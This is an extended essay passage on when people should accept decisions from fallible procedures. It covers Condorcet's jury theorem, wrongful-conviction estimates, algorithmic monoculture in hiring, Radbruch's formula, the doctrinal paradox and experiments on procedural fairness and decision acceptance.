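Even a fairly inaccurate procedure may be better than leaving everyone to follow their own judgment. Suppose a jury in Prejuria has correctly acquitted a shopkeeper, but each of her ten neighbours will leave her alone only if he thinks she is innocent. Each neighbour judges such cases correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. She is safe only if all ten judge correctly, and the chance of that is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 2.8 per cent. If each neighbour were right 95 per cent of the time, her chance of being safe would still be only about 60 per cent, and with fifty such neighbours it would be about 8 per cent.

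If the neighbours accept every acquittal, an innocent defendant is safe whenever the jury gets her case right. But the neighbours must also leave alone any guilty people the jury acquits.

The figure of 2.8 per cent assumes that the neighbours make their mistakes independently and that any one of them can undo the verdict. If they all gossiped until they agreed, and were right 70 per cent of the time, she would be safe 70 per cent of the time. And while one person can undo an acquittal, a tax can pay for school meals even if three people in ten refuse to contribute. The example shows only that people lose much of the benefit of a reasonably accurate procedure if they obey it selectively. It doesn't explain why the procedure should be accurate, since neighbours who all agreed to respect a coin flip could protect everyone it acquitted.

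### The jury theorem

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the *jury theorem*, which seems to imply that democratic decisions can be much more than modestly accurate. Suppose three people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.216, and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time, more often than any single voter.

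Larger groups do better still. If each voter has only a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time with 1,001 voters and about 98 per cent of the time with 10,001. (Estlund's figures of 69 and 99.97 per cent for 1,000 and 10,000 voters are wrong.) A coin with a 51 per cent chance of landing heads works the same way. Over many tosses, the share of heads settles very close to 51 per cent, so it is almost certain to be more than half.

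Estlund declines to rely on the theorem, but not because voters influence one another, which is the most common objection. The theorem requires statistical independence, which means that Joe's chance of being right must be the same whether or not Jane is right. Voters can meet this condition even if they listen to the same commentator, provided they have some skill at knowing when to follow her, and they can fail it while thinking for themselves if they think alike. Estlund concludes that nobody yet understands well enough how much influence is compatible with the theorem.

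His main objection is that we can't assume voters do better than chance. Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress often vote against each other. If one party is right 55 per cent of the time on those votes, the other is right only 45 per cent of the time, and a shared prejudice or misinformation could easily make the average member right less than half the time. In that case, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each of 10,001 voters has a 49 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

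Estlund also raises what he calls the *disjunction problem*, which is that what counts as chance depends on how the ballot lists the options. Suppose a town can build no bridge, a two-lane bridge or a four-lane bridge, and no bridge is the right answer. Each voter has a 34 per cent chance of choosing the right answer, slightly better than random, and a 33 per cent chance of choosing each of the others. With 1,001 such voters, the right answer gets the most votes about 49 per cent of the time, and this chance rises as the electorate grows. But if the ballot asks only whether to build a bridge, and the same people vote in line with the same opinions, about 66 per cent of them will say yes and the majority will almost certainly be wrong. The assumption that voters do at least as well as a coin on yes-or-no questions is therefore not a modest one.

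Estlund relies on discussion instead. In his version of the story of the blind men and the elephant, each man touches a different part. None of them would guess that it is an elephant, so counting their votes wouldn't help, but they might work it out by talking. He admits that groupthink and polarisation can spoil this, and he gives no detailed account of when discussion helps. Still, he argues that we can have reason to trust a method without knowing the right answers. For example, we can expect students who work together to do better on a biology test than each would alone, even if we haven't seen the questions. This is a fair point, but it gives no estimate of how accurate democracies are, and it won't persuade someone who thinks political debate usually makes people's judgment worse.

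### How often courts convict innocent people

There are rough estimates of how accurate criminal trials are, because new evidence can sometimes settle whether the defendant committed the crime. Exonerations undercount wrongful convictions, since many innocent prisoners never prove their innocence.

The best-known estimate comes from a 2014 study led by the American law professor Samuel Gross. It found that at least 4.1 per cent of people sentenced to death in the United States between 1973 and 2004 were probably innocent, although courts had formally cleared only 1.6 per cent, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Lawyers and judges examine death-row cases unusually closely, but they pay less attention once a prisoner's sentence changes to life imprisonment. The researchers therefore used *survival analysis*, a method from medicine that estimates how many patients would eventually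 have some outcome if none of them left the study. They treated exoneration as the outcome and leaving death row as leaving the study. In a passage quoted in The Nation's *Most of the Innocent People Sentenced to Death Have Not Been Exonerated*, the study estimated what would happen if "all death-sentenced defendants remained under sentence of death indefinitely".

This figure may not apply to other crimes. According to the study, as quoted in the Austin Chronicle, death sentences made up less than 0.1 per cent of prison sentences but about 12 per cent of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012. Closer scrutiny of capital cases could explain some of that difference, but courts may also make more mistakes in them.

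A study of 714 Virginia murder and sexual assault convictions from the 1970s and 1980s produced a higher estimate of wrongful convictions, 11.6 per cent, according to the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. Urban Institute researchers had published earlier findings in 2012, then used court records to learn more about how each conviction came about and reclassified the cases. The criminologist Charles Loeffler used prisoners' own reports and arrived at 6 per cent. In Penn Arts & Sciences' *Wrongful Convictions Reported for 6 Percent of Crimes*, he calls this an upper bound, because inaccurate reports would tend to inflate it.

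All of these rates are far above the 0.027 per cent that US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia quoted from a newspaper article in 2006, according to Newsweek's *How many are sentenced to death in the United States*. The studies cover different crimes and periods, so averaging them would be a mistake. They make an error rate of a few per cent plausible for serious crimes, but they are much weaker evidence about theft or drug offences.

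An error rate of 4 per cent doesn't by itself show that trials do better than chance. It means that 96 per cent of convictions are correct, which is clearly better than convicting defendants at random if 90 per cent of defendants are guilty, but slightly worse if 97 per cent are. None of these estimates includes the share of defendants who are guilty or the number of guilty people juries acquit.

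Still, criminal trials show that people can accept a procedure knowing that it makes serious mistakes. If 4 per cent of the 10,000 people a country convicts are innocent, everyone can know that about 400 innocent people are being punished without knowing who they are. How much error people will accept may depend on the penalty. *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty*, a study in Japan, cites earlier work in which attitudes to capital punishment shifted once the stated rate of false convictions reached a point between 1 and 4.1 per cent. Someone could therefore accept jury verdicts as grounds for prison but not for execution.

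Dishonesty and misconduct, as well as bad luck, lead to wrongful convictions. According to *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, perjury or false accusation contributed to 64.7 per cent of recorded US exonerations and official misconduct to 61.6 per cent, with many cases involving both. Wrongful convictions also fall unevenly on the population. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Wrongful convictions disproportionately affect Black Americans, report shows* (2022) reports that Black people make up under 14 per cent of the US population but 53 per cent of people exonerated of serious crimes. These figures don't compare error rates, because the racial makeup of exonerations also depends on how many people of each race courts convict and whose cases lawyers reopen. But they are a reason to ask who bears a procedure's mistakes as well as how many it makes.

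### When a good average hides a bad record

Suppose 100 of the legislature's 1,000 proposals concern the language rights of a permanent minority. The totals are the same as before, but the legislature's record on these proposals is quite different from its record on the rest.

| | Language rights | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 | 900 |
| Enacted | 50 | 450 |
| Enacted laws that justice permits | 20 of 50 (40%) | 380 of 450 (84%) |
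| Share of all proposals that justice permits | 60% | 60% |
| Required laws that the legislature enacts | 4 of 20 (20%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |

The legislature still scores 80 per cent overall on both measures, but on language rights it does worse than a coin flip on both. This could happen because most voters know little about the minority's situation and lose nothing by ignoring it, so their mistakes all go in the same direction.

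Estlund points out that even large famines usually affect only a small fraction of a country's people, so a well-fed majority that voted for its own interests could let one happen. He is willing to put some rights beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, but he doubts that a list of rights could protect minorities from every such misfortune, so he thinks voters also have to care about justice and the common good.

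This may be true, but then the procedure's accuracy depends on the majority's good will towards the minority. Members of the minority might have good evidence that the majority lacks it. They could then accept that democracy tends to make just decisions in general but deny that it does so about their language. This objection resembles Dana's refusal to accept democratic control of taxes as a separate procedure, but it is stronger because it rests on a record of bad decisions rather than a disputed theory of justice.

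Weighting decisions by importance would help only if the neglected questions received enough weight to bring down the total. It would be better to require that a procedure beat chance on each major kind of question it decides. If it fails on one, another body, such as a court or a regional assembly, could take over that subject, provided that all qualified points of view could accept that it would do better. But it is hard to decide what counts as a kind of question. If we divide the subjects finely enough, any fallible procedure will have a bad record on some of them.

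Hiring software shows how an average can hide differences between positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one company, pymetrics, using applicants' performance in online games. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.9. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But 10.6 per cent of individual positions fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. The study didn't test who would have done the jobs well, so it doesn't establish that the unequal recommendations were errors.

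### When the same people lose every time

Even a procedure that is equally accurate on every subject can concentrate its mistakes on a few people. If ten public offices each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of eligible applicants, and 1,000 eligible people apply to all ten, there will be about 1,000 wrongful refusals. If the offices err independently, almost certainly nobody will be refused by all ten. But if they all use the same system, which is just as accurate and judges each person the same way every time, about 100 people will be refused by all ten and the rest by none.

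Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many institutions *algorithmic monoculture*. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that institutions sharing training data or models would tend to reject the same people. It found that sharing training data reliably had this effect, but the results for systems built on a shared general-purpose model were mixed. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found the pattern in commercial systems already in use, but noted that this could be because the systems share a flaw or because some cases, such as a noisy recording, are hard for any system.

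The pymetrics data show how this can affect real applicants. Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10 per cent from all four, and among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4 per cent from all ten. These rates were significantly higher than Bommasani and colleagues calculated for independent decisions with the same rejection rate at each position. They made the same comparison with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found results consistent with independent decisions. But total exclusion wasn't inevitable. When the company ran a sample of applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52.

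Using different AI models may not make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random guesses among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a simulated job market where each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview from any of 20 firms that had picked their models at random. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, the figure would be about 0.3 per cent. Some of that gap is harmless, because good judges should agree about a weak application.

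*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in ten models from different companies. It compares each model before and after *post-training*, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants by their qualifications, but the share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. The new share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across groups defined by race, sex and age, mainly because post-training made the models less favourable to older applicants.

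Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared algorithm need not leave more people out of work. If three people apply for two jobs, one will be unemployed even if both firms rank them identically, because the second firm hires the first firm's runner-up. This is correct when the number of jobs is fixed. It doesn't apply to the ten public offices, where wrongly refusing one eligible person doesn't give anyone else a place.

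Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously. They describe a 2021 model in which two firms can each keep their own hiring algorithm or adopt a more accurate shared one. Each firm does better by adopting the shared algorithm, whatever the other does, but together they hire better people if both keep their own. This is because the shared algorithm makes the same mistake twice, while separate algorithms can make up for each other's mistakes. Combining many algorithms into one could recover the lost information, though it isn't clear that this would be practical. One advantage of a shared system is that a bias in it may be easier to find and correct.

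This is a problem for any standard that judges institutions one at a time. Every office could truthfully say that it uses the most accurate system available, even if they would all make better decisions if they used different systems from one another. Estlund's distinction between a test and a system of tests suggests that we should also judge the offices together. An eligible person refused by all ten might accept that the software is usually right and still reasonably object that every office she can turn to uses it.

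## Verdicts that an accepted procedure cannot make legitimate

A legislature with only modest epistemic value will pass many unjust laws, and some of them may be terrible. Estlund doesn't think that a good procedure makes all of them binding. In chapter VI of *Democratic Authority*, he sorts laws into four classes:

- Some supposed laws have no proper procedural source. If a general dissolves parliament and sets a tax by decree, the decree is neither legitimate nor authoritative, even if the tax is just.
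- Some laws are unjust but still legitimate and authoritative, such as a tax that is moderately too high.
- Some laws come from a proper procedure but would destroy it, such as a law that takes the vote away from women or black people. They are neither legitimate nor authoritative.
- Some laws do democracy no harm but are too cruel to bind anyone. His example is a law that punishes some crime by boiling the offender in oil.

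He doesn't say exactly where the boundaries lie, because he thinks that would take a full moral theory.

He would like the theory that explains democracy's authority to also explain why disenfranchisement is an exception. One explanation is that excluding a minority, as literacy tests did in the American South, makes the procedure less likely to reach just decisions. But this doesn't establish which restrictions go too far. Raising the voting age from 18 to 19 also takes the vote away from some people, and few would say that everyone may ignore such a law.

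A vote to boil offenders in oil must be illegitimate for a different reason, since an electorate could do this and remain perfectly democratic. Some theorists, such as Corey Brettschneider, try to explain all the exceptions by democratic values alone. Estlund sees no need to, because morality includes more than democracy and can limit what a democracy may do.

### Whether a terrible law proves that the procedure was faulty

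However good a procedure is, it could produce a terrible law, because its results depend on what the voters think, and they might think anything. Estlund takes seriously the idea that a proper procedure could never produce such a law, but knows of no good argument for it. If the idea were true, we wouldn't need a separate limit, because any terrible law would show that something had gone wrong earlier, perhaps in the debate or the count. We can usually find a defect in the procedure behind a terrible law, but real procedures always have defects, so finding one doesn't show that a better procedure would have prevented the law.

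A terrible law can be evidence of a faulty procedure. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure that a legislature is sound, and we think an unsound one would be a hundred times as likely as a sound one to vote for boiling people in oil. If the legislature votes for it, we should then be only about 50 per cent sure that it is sound. That is a good reason to investigate the legislature, but the law would be just as cruel if the investigation found no fault.

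### Rawls's limits and civil disobedience

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that citizens of a nearly just society normally have a duty to comply with unjust laws, because every workable constitution will produce some. But he thinks the burden of injustice should fall more or less evenly on different groups over time, and shouldn't weigh too heavily on anyone in a particular case. Citizens also don't have to accept the denial of their own or other people's basic liberties.

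Rawls's condition about even burdens lets a minority object to a series of laws as a whole, which Estlund's classes don't cover. A linguistic minority that loses every vote about its schools may be unable to point to any single law as terrible. Each law might be only moderately unjust, like the tax, and so would seem to bind.

Rawls defined *civil disobedience* as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Protesters accept the legal consequences, which helps show that they respect the legal system as a whole. He would normally reserve it for clear and substantial injustices, especially violations of equal basic liberties, and only after ordinary appeals to the majority had failed. He thought people shouldn't normally use it against tax laws, because it is too hard to tell whether economic policies are just. On his view, Dana should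 campaign against the school-meals tax but not occupy the tax office.

Estlund also allows civil disobedience against laws that are seriously unjust but not so bad that they have no claim to legitimacy or authority. A law that is merely mistaken doesn't justify it. If members of the linguistic minority occupy the education ministry, they may have a real duty to obey the law but stronger reasons to protest, and the police may still be entitled to remove them. In chapter X he adds that disruptive protest can sometimes improve public debate when powerful people have kept certain arguments from being heard.

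The duty to support a majority's decision may also depend on whether its opponents have other ways to object. In defending that duty, González-Ricoy assumes that votes count equally and that citizens can associate, demonstrate and submit initiatives to parliament. Where they can't, his reasons for supporting the outcome may be weaker or may not apply. He also leaves out decisions that affect outsiders, such as declarations of war and limits on greenhouse gases. A fair vote among citizens does little to justify such decisions to people abroad who will suffer the consequences but had no vote.

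Rawls left the decision to disobey to each citizen. Citizens can decide wrongly, but he held that anarchy would not follow as long as their ideas of justice agreed closely enough. Protesters appeal to that shared idea of justice, and the final court of appeal is the electorate as a whole. Appealing to the electorate suits a protest aimed at changing people's minds, but it is less help to someone whom the state will punish cruelly tomorrow, or to a minority whose claims the electorate has ignored for decades.

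### Radbruch's formula

After 1945, German courts had to decide whether to treat Nazi statutes as law. In *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946), the legal philosopher and former justice minister Gustav Radbruch proposed what became known as *Radbruch's formula*. Under this formula, an enacted law takes precedence even when it is unjust, unless its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. He thought it impossible to draw this line more sharply, but he drew a clearer one for statutes that deliberately betray equality, which he considered the core of justice. He held that such statutes, including those that treated people as subhuman, are not law at all.

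Radbruch gives unjust statutes this much protection because he thinks legal certainty is itself part of justice. People shouldn't face one interpretation of the law today and a different one tomorrow.

One of Radbruch's cases concerns Puttfarken, a justice department clerk who informed on a merchant named Göttig for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. A court condemned Göttig to death. After the war, a court in Thuringia sentenced Puttfarken to life imprisonment as an accomplice to murder, which implied that Göttig's judges were murderers. Radbruch thought the judges could be guilty of murder only if they had perverted the law, for example by applying a statute that wasn't law or by imposing a death sentence that made a mockery of justice.

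Saxony's chief public prosecutor made a procedural argument against Nazi legislation and also appealed to human rights. The legislation rested on the Enabling Act of 1933, which passed after Hitler had Communist deputies arrested and after storm troopers threatened others. In Estlund's terms, the statutes had no proper procedural source. But Radbruch reports a colleague's warning that the absence of the Communists wasn't the only reason the Act got the two-thirds majority it required. He also asks how far a regime that takes power by revolution can make valid law. Radbruch's own formula doesn't depend on either point, because it condemns a statute for its content.

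The formula is about legal validity, whereas Estlund's limits are about legitimacy and authority. H. L. A. Hart thought it clearer to say that an evil statute can be law but too evil to obey. Someone who agrees with Hart can still accept Estlund's moral limits.

To protect legal certainty, Radbruch wanted a higher court or new legislation to invalidate unjust statutes, rather than leaving this to every judge. This was sensible advice in 1946, but no court was likely to do this while Hitler ruled. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on Radbruch's formula in a 1996 decision about killings at the East German border, when it too was judging a state that no longer existed.

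A harder question is whether officials may carry out unlawful or unjust sentences. A court in Halle condemned an executioner's assistant named Kleine to death for his part in unlawful executions. He had taken part in 931 executions in about a year, for 26,433 Reichsmarks. Radbruch argued that executioners don't have to check whether a sentence is lawful, and are guilty only if they depart from it. This may be right as a rule of criminal law, but it is hard to accept as a moral rule. On Estlund's view, if a law required offenders to be boiled in oil, the executioner would have neither a duty nor permission to carry out the sentence.

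### Whether limits bring back verdict-by-verdict acceptance

The appeal of accepting a procedure was that people could disagree about its verdicts and still treat them as binding. Limits seem to take this advantage away:

1. A verdict binds people only if it is not too unjust.
2. So before complying, a citizen has to judge whether this particular verdict is too unjust.
3. That is a judgment about the verdict's content, not about the procedure.
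4. Citizens disagree about how unjust verdicts are, just as they disagree about which verdicts are unjust.
5. So they will disagree about which verdicts bind, even if they all accept the procedure.

Dana, for instance, might accept that the state may enforce a legislature's decisions within limits, but say that a tax for school meals is theft, which exceeds those limits. Her objection to the tax then becomes an objection to its legitimacy.

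One reply is that the limit depends on how grave an injustice is, not on whether the verdict is correct. Suppose that 100 of a legislature's 500 laws are unjust, including two that are terrible. Under a correctness theory, all 100 are illegitimate, while the limit rules out only the two terrible ones. Dana may be right that the tax is unjust, but she needs a much stronger argument to put it in the same class as boiling people in oil.

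A limit on which verdicts are binding doesn't require people to assess every verdict carefully. Radbruch mentions that even under Germany's wartime military code, soldiers had no duty to obey orders that served criminal purposes. A soldier can refuse to shoot prisoners without judging whether each order to dig a trench is wise. Similarly, a promise to do whatever a friend asks next weekend may cover a lot of tedious gardening even though it doesn't cover murder.

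This reply answers the claim that limits turn epistemic proceduralism into a correctness theory. A legitimate verdict still gets its legitimacy from the procedure, even though a verdict's content can cancel that legitimacy. But people still disagree about which verdicts are gravely wrong, including on some of the most important questions. Someone who thinks abortion kills a child may regard a law permitting it as monstrous, while someone else may think the same of a law that forces women to give birth. If each citizen decides where the limit lies, neither side will have to accept defeat.

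Estlund can say that one side is wrong about the limit, because qualified acceptability is not his only condition of legitimacy. But his theory then has a smaller version of the problem of disagreement that he found in correctness theories.

### Great mistakes and clear mistakes

Another possible limit is that people may disregard a verdict when it is *clearly* mistaken. This differs from a limit on great mistakes, because a great mistake can be hard to notice. In Raz's example of a long addition, the total can be off by thousands without anyone noticing. Similarly, when a careful trial convicts an innocent man, the mistake may not be clear to anyone except him. A clear mistake may also not matter at all, as when a court judgment gives the wrong day of the week for a contract.

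If people could reject only clearly mistaken verdicts, they could avoid redoing the procedure's work, but they would still have to agree on which mistakes are clear. Appeal courts in England and Scotland have a similar problem, since they may overturn a trial judge's finding of fact if it is "plainly wrong", although the judge saw the witnesses and usually knows the case better. Perry, in *Plainly Wrong*, argues that an appeal court can't rationally believe both that the judge is the better fact-finder and that the judge got this fact wrong. On Perry's account, the court should give up whichever belief it is less confident of, so a finding is plainly wrong if the court is more confident that the judge erred than that the judge is the better fact-finder.

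On this account, an error can be plain even if it takes a lot of work to find. In 1985 the *Ikarian Reefer*, a ship that its owners had insured for $3 million, ran aground off Sierra Leone. The trial judge believed the captain, who said that he had changed course to save time and had mistaken two impacts for collisions with floating logs. The Court of Appeal re-examined the evidence. The ship's first officer testified, without contradiction, that he had told the captain they were off course, and the captain then steered closer to the shoals. The court concluded that the grounding was deliberate. Perry also describes a boundary dispute in which the appeal judge found the factual issue hard but still overturned the trial judge's answer. The appeal judges had to redo much of the trial judges' work to find these mistakes, unlike the obviously wrong total in Raz's example.

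Perry limits his account to findings of fact, and it would work poorly as a limit on the authority of laws. Dana may be more confident that the tax is unjust than that the legislature judges justice better than she does. If that released her from the duty to pay, the most stubborn citizens would have the fewest duties. We could require a mistake to be both great and clear, which would rule out boiling people in oil and leave the tax binding. But if "clear" means clear to the person who has to obey, prejudice can still keep the officials who enforce an injustice from recognizing it.

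Raz's theory has a related difficulty. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises the theory's condition that people can justifiably follow an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy. Setting a limit on verdicts involves a similar choice. If the limit applies only when people can reliably recognise that a verdict has crossed it, some terrible verdicts will be binding, but if it also applies when they can't, they may have no way of knowing what they ought to do.

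### Courts as a second procedure

Citizens could avoid deciding for themselves which laws cross the limit by accepting a second procedure alongside the legislature's, such as a constitutional court with the power to strike down laws. Dana could then argue in court that the tax crosses the limit, and pay it if she lost.

For this to work, the court can't simply ask what it would have decided in the legislature's place, or it would become a second legislature. English administrative law has a test meant to avoid this, under which a court may overturn an official's decision as unreasonable. Perry proposes in *Wednesbury Unreasonableness* that a decision is unreasonable, roughly, if the court's evidence entitles it to conclude that the decision was wrong given the evidence the official had. On this test, a court that suspects a decision was wrong but lacks the evidence to conclude that it was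 would have to let the decision stand.

But courts can also approve terrible decisions. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had stayed in an area from which the army had excluded everyone of Japanese ancestry. If a court's approval always settles the matter, there is no limit on what the legislature and the court can do together. If it doesn't, someone must judge whether the court itself has gone too far, and that can't always be a higher court.

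Ultimately, individuals have to decide. Courts mean they have to do so much less often and give people a common answer to most disputes about the limit, which is a large practical advantage. But courts can't relieve an executioner of all responsibility for considering what he is about to do.

### A verdict that none of the judges believes

A verdict can also seem unacceptable because of how the votes combine, even if it is neither cruel nor a threat to democracy. Suppose three judges hear a claim for damages. The defendant is liable if and only if she owed the claimant a duty of care (P), acted carelessly (Q) and caused his injury (R). Each judge rejects a different one of these conditions.

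| | P: duty | Q: carelessness | R: cause | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Abbott | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge Brook | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Cole | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant is liable if the judges vote on each issue and apply the law to the results, but she wins three to nothing if they vote directly on liability.

In articles from 1986 and 1993, the American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager analysed this kind of problem in courts, and it became known as the *doctrinal paradox*. The philosopher Philip Pettit showed that it can affect any group that wants to give consistent reasons for its decisions, and called the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. In one of Pettit's examples, workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. A majority agrees with each of the three reasons for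 doing so, but every worker rejects at least one reason and so opposes the plan.

Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem affects every voting method that accepts any consistent set of opinions from each person, gives everyone equal influence, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. When the questions are logically connected like those in the damages claim, any such method will sometimes fail to give a complete and consistent set of answers. The judges' strange result therefore doesn't show that they chose a defective method they could easily replace.

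Whether the judges must accept the result depends on what they agreed to. Agreeing that the majority decides doesn't settle the question, because both methods use majority voting. If the court already had a rule of voting issue by issue, the judges have accepted a procedure that makes the defendant liable, and they ought to give judgment against her. If they choose the method after seeing the table, they are choosing the verdict. Kornhauser and Sager suggested that judges discuss and vote on which method suits each case. That allows for differences between cases, but it also lets judges pick the method that gives the result they want.

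In *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a 1991 US Supreme Court case, a justice accepted this kind of result. Five of the nine justices thought Fulminante's confession to a murder was coerced. Justice Anthony Kennedy disagreed, and on his own view the conviction should have stood. But he accepted the majority's finding and considered whether the use of a coerced confession had been harmless. He thought it hadn't, and his vote gave Fulminante a new trial. If each justice had voted only on the final result according to his or her own views, Fulminante would have lost five to four.

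Accepting the procedure commits Judge Abbott to giving the judgment, but she doesn't have to believe that the defendant is liable, just as Kennedy didn't have to believe that the confession was coerced. The defendant may complain that no judge thinks she should pay, but the claimant can answer that each of the defendant's three defences was rejected by two judges.

The verdict may even be correct. Suppose each judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each issue, all their errors are independent, and each issue was equally likely to go either way before the votes. A two-to-one vote then makes each of P, Q and R 80 per cent likely, so the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If the judges trust one another as much as themselves, they should think the defendant is slightly more likely to be liable than not. If each judge is right only 75 per cent of the time,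 the chance falls to about 42 per cent.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz compared the accuracy of the two methods in 2006. Neither method is always better. If each judge is again right about each issue 80 per cent of the time, issue-by-issue voting finds a truly liable defendant liable about 72 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for a direct vote. But if P is false and the other two propositions are true, issue-by-issue voting wrongly finds the defendant liable about 8.3 per cent of the time, against 4.5 per cent for a direct vote. A court that especially wants to avoid wrongly holding defendants liable therefore has a reason to prefer a direct vote on liability.

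The court could also adopt a rule in advance that nobody is liable unless at least one judge thinks so. This rule wouldn't make acceptance depend on each verdict, because it applies according to how the judges vote and not whether anyone finds the result too unjust. But the court would then have to say that P, Q and R are all true and that the defendant isn't liable. If the judges are right 80 per cent of the time, the court would also sometimes reject a claim that is more likely than not to be good.

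## What people accept after losing: the experiments

The arguments so far concern what people ought to accept. Since the 1970s, psychologists and political scientists have also measured what people do accept when a decision goes against them. These measurements can't show whether a procedure meets Estlund's acceptability requirement, which doesn't depend on how many people actually agree.

The experiments are still relevant to other parts of the argument. Hansson showed that Dana can consistently want the state to introduce a tax she voted against, but did not show that many people think as she does. The juries in Prejuria can end the anarchy only if people comply with verdicts they disagree with, so it matters how willing people are to do that.

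### A chance to speak

Psychologists use *procedural justice* to mean how fair people think a procedure is. Research on it began with John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's work on legal disputes. According to Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), Thibaut, Walker and their students found that people consider some ways of settling a dispute much fairer than others, whatever the outcome. *What is procedural justice?* describes Thibaut and Walker's distinction between control over the chance to present evidence (*process control*) and control over the final decision (*decision control*). The parties to a trial usually have a lot of process control but no decision control.

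Later experiments found that a chance to speak makes a procedure seem fairer even when it can't change the result, so getting the result they deserve may not be the only reason people want process control. In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on their work targets only after the experimenter had fixed them. These students thought the procedure was fairer than students who had no chance to comment did, but less fair than students who spoke before the decision did.

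Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler explained this by proposing that people infer their standing from how an authority treats them. If it listens politely, they conclude that it respects them. Lind and colleagues asked American and Japanese students to rate ways of resolving an imaginary dispute. Judgments about respect seemed to explain why a chance to speak made a procedure seem fairer. The link between recognition of status and perceived fairness was stronger among the Americans.

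This gives people a reason to accept a procedure whether or not they win. But in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the research, MacCoun (2005) warned that people's preference for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". An employer could hold hearings about redundancies it had already decided on, and the staff might think the process fairer as a result. On Estlund's view, such hearings would add nothing to the procedure's epistemic value, because they come too late to improve the decision.

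Researchers also found that people judge institutions and decisions partly by different standards. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, report that people's satisfaction with a decision depends more on whether the outcome was fair, while their opinion of the institution that made it depends more on whether the procedure was fair. A review of political studies by Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova (2024), *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system*, found a similar pattern in 69 samples with 50,814 respondents. People who thought officials followed fair procedures tended to have a better opinion of the political system. Perceived fairness was less strongly linked to opinions of particular decisions and procedures, and the strength of the relationship varied a lot between samples.

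These correlations could be misleading. Suppose everyone who wins the referendum on the school-meals tax calls it fair and accepts the result, while everyone who loses calls it rigged and rejects the result. Perceived fairness would then predict acceptance perfectly, even though the procedure was the same for everyone.

### Winning compared with the procedure

To separate these effects, researchers have to vary both the procedure and the result. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) did this in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, using 27 experimental comparisons in Sweden. In 18 of them, participants gave their opinion on an issue, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools, and then read about an imaginary decision on it. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision (for example, expert administrators or voters in a referendum) and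 what they decided. Participants then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were "to accept and comply with the decision".

The other nine comparisons involved real decisions. The researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. The students discussed the options, and the researchers then used a randomly chosen procedure to decide.

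Esaiasson and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. In one experiment with 312 adults, mostly travellers at Gothenburg's central station, acceptance was 0.10 higher when voters rather than experts decided about religious symbols, and 0.40 higher when the participant agreed with the decision. These differences are about 0.6 and 2.4 points on the original seven-point scale.

The same experiment helps explain the earlier correlations. Holding a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and each unit of perceived fairness was associated with 0.378 more acceptance. By making the process seem fairer, the referendum added about 0.285 × 0.378, or 0.11, to acceptance. But winning also raised perceived fairness, by 0.196, and directly raised acceptance by another 0.323. So people who think a process is fair accept its results more readily, but partly because they are more likely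 to have got what they wanted.

Winning significantly increased acceptance in all 27 comparisons, while the supposedly better procedure did so in only seven. The median effect was 0.34 for winning and 0.04 for the procedure, a larger difference than Esaiasson and colleagues suggest when they describe the effect of winning as about twice as large. In a further experiment on a local begging ban, with a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults, winning raised acceptance by 0.42. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the council raised it by 0.02, which was not statistically significant. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people also considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

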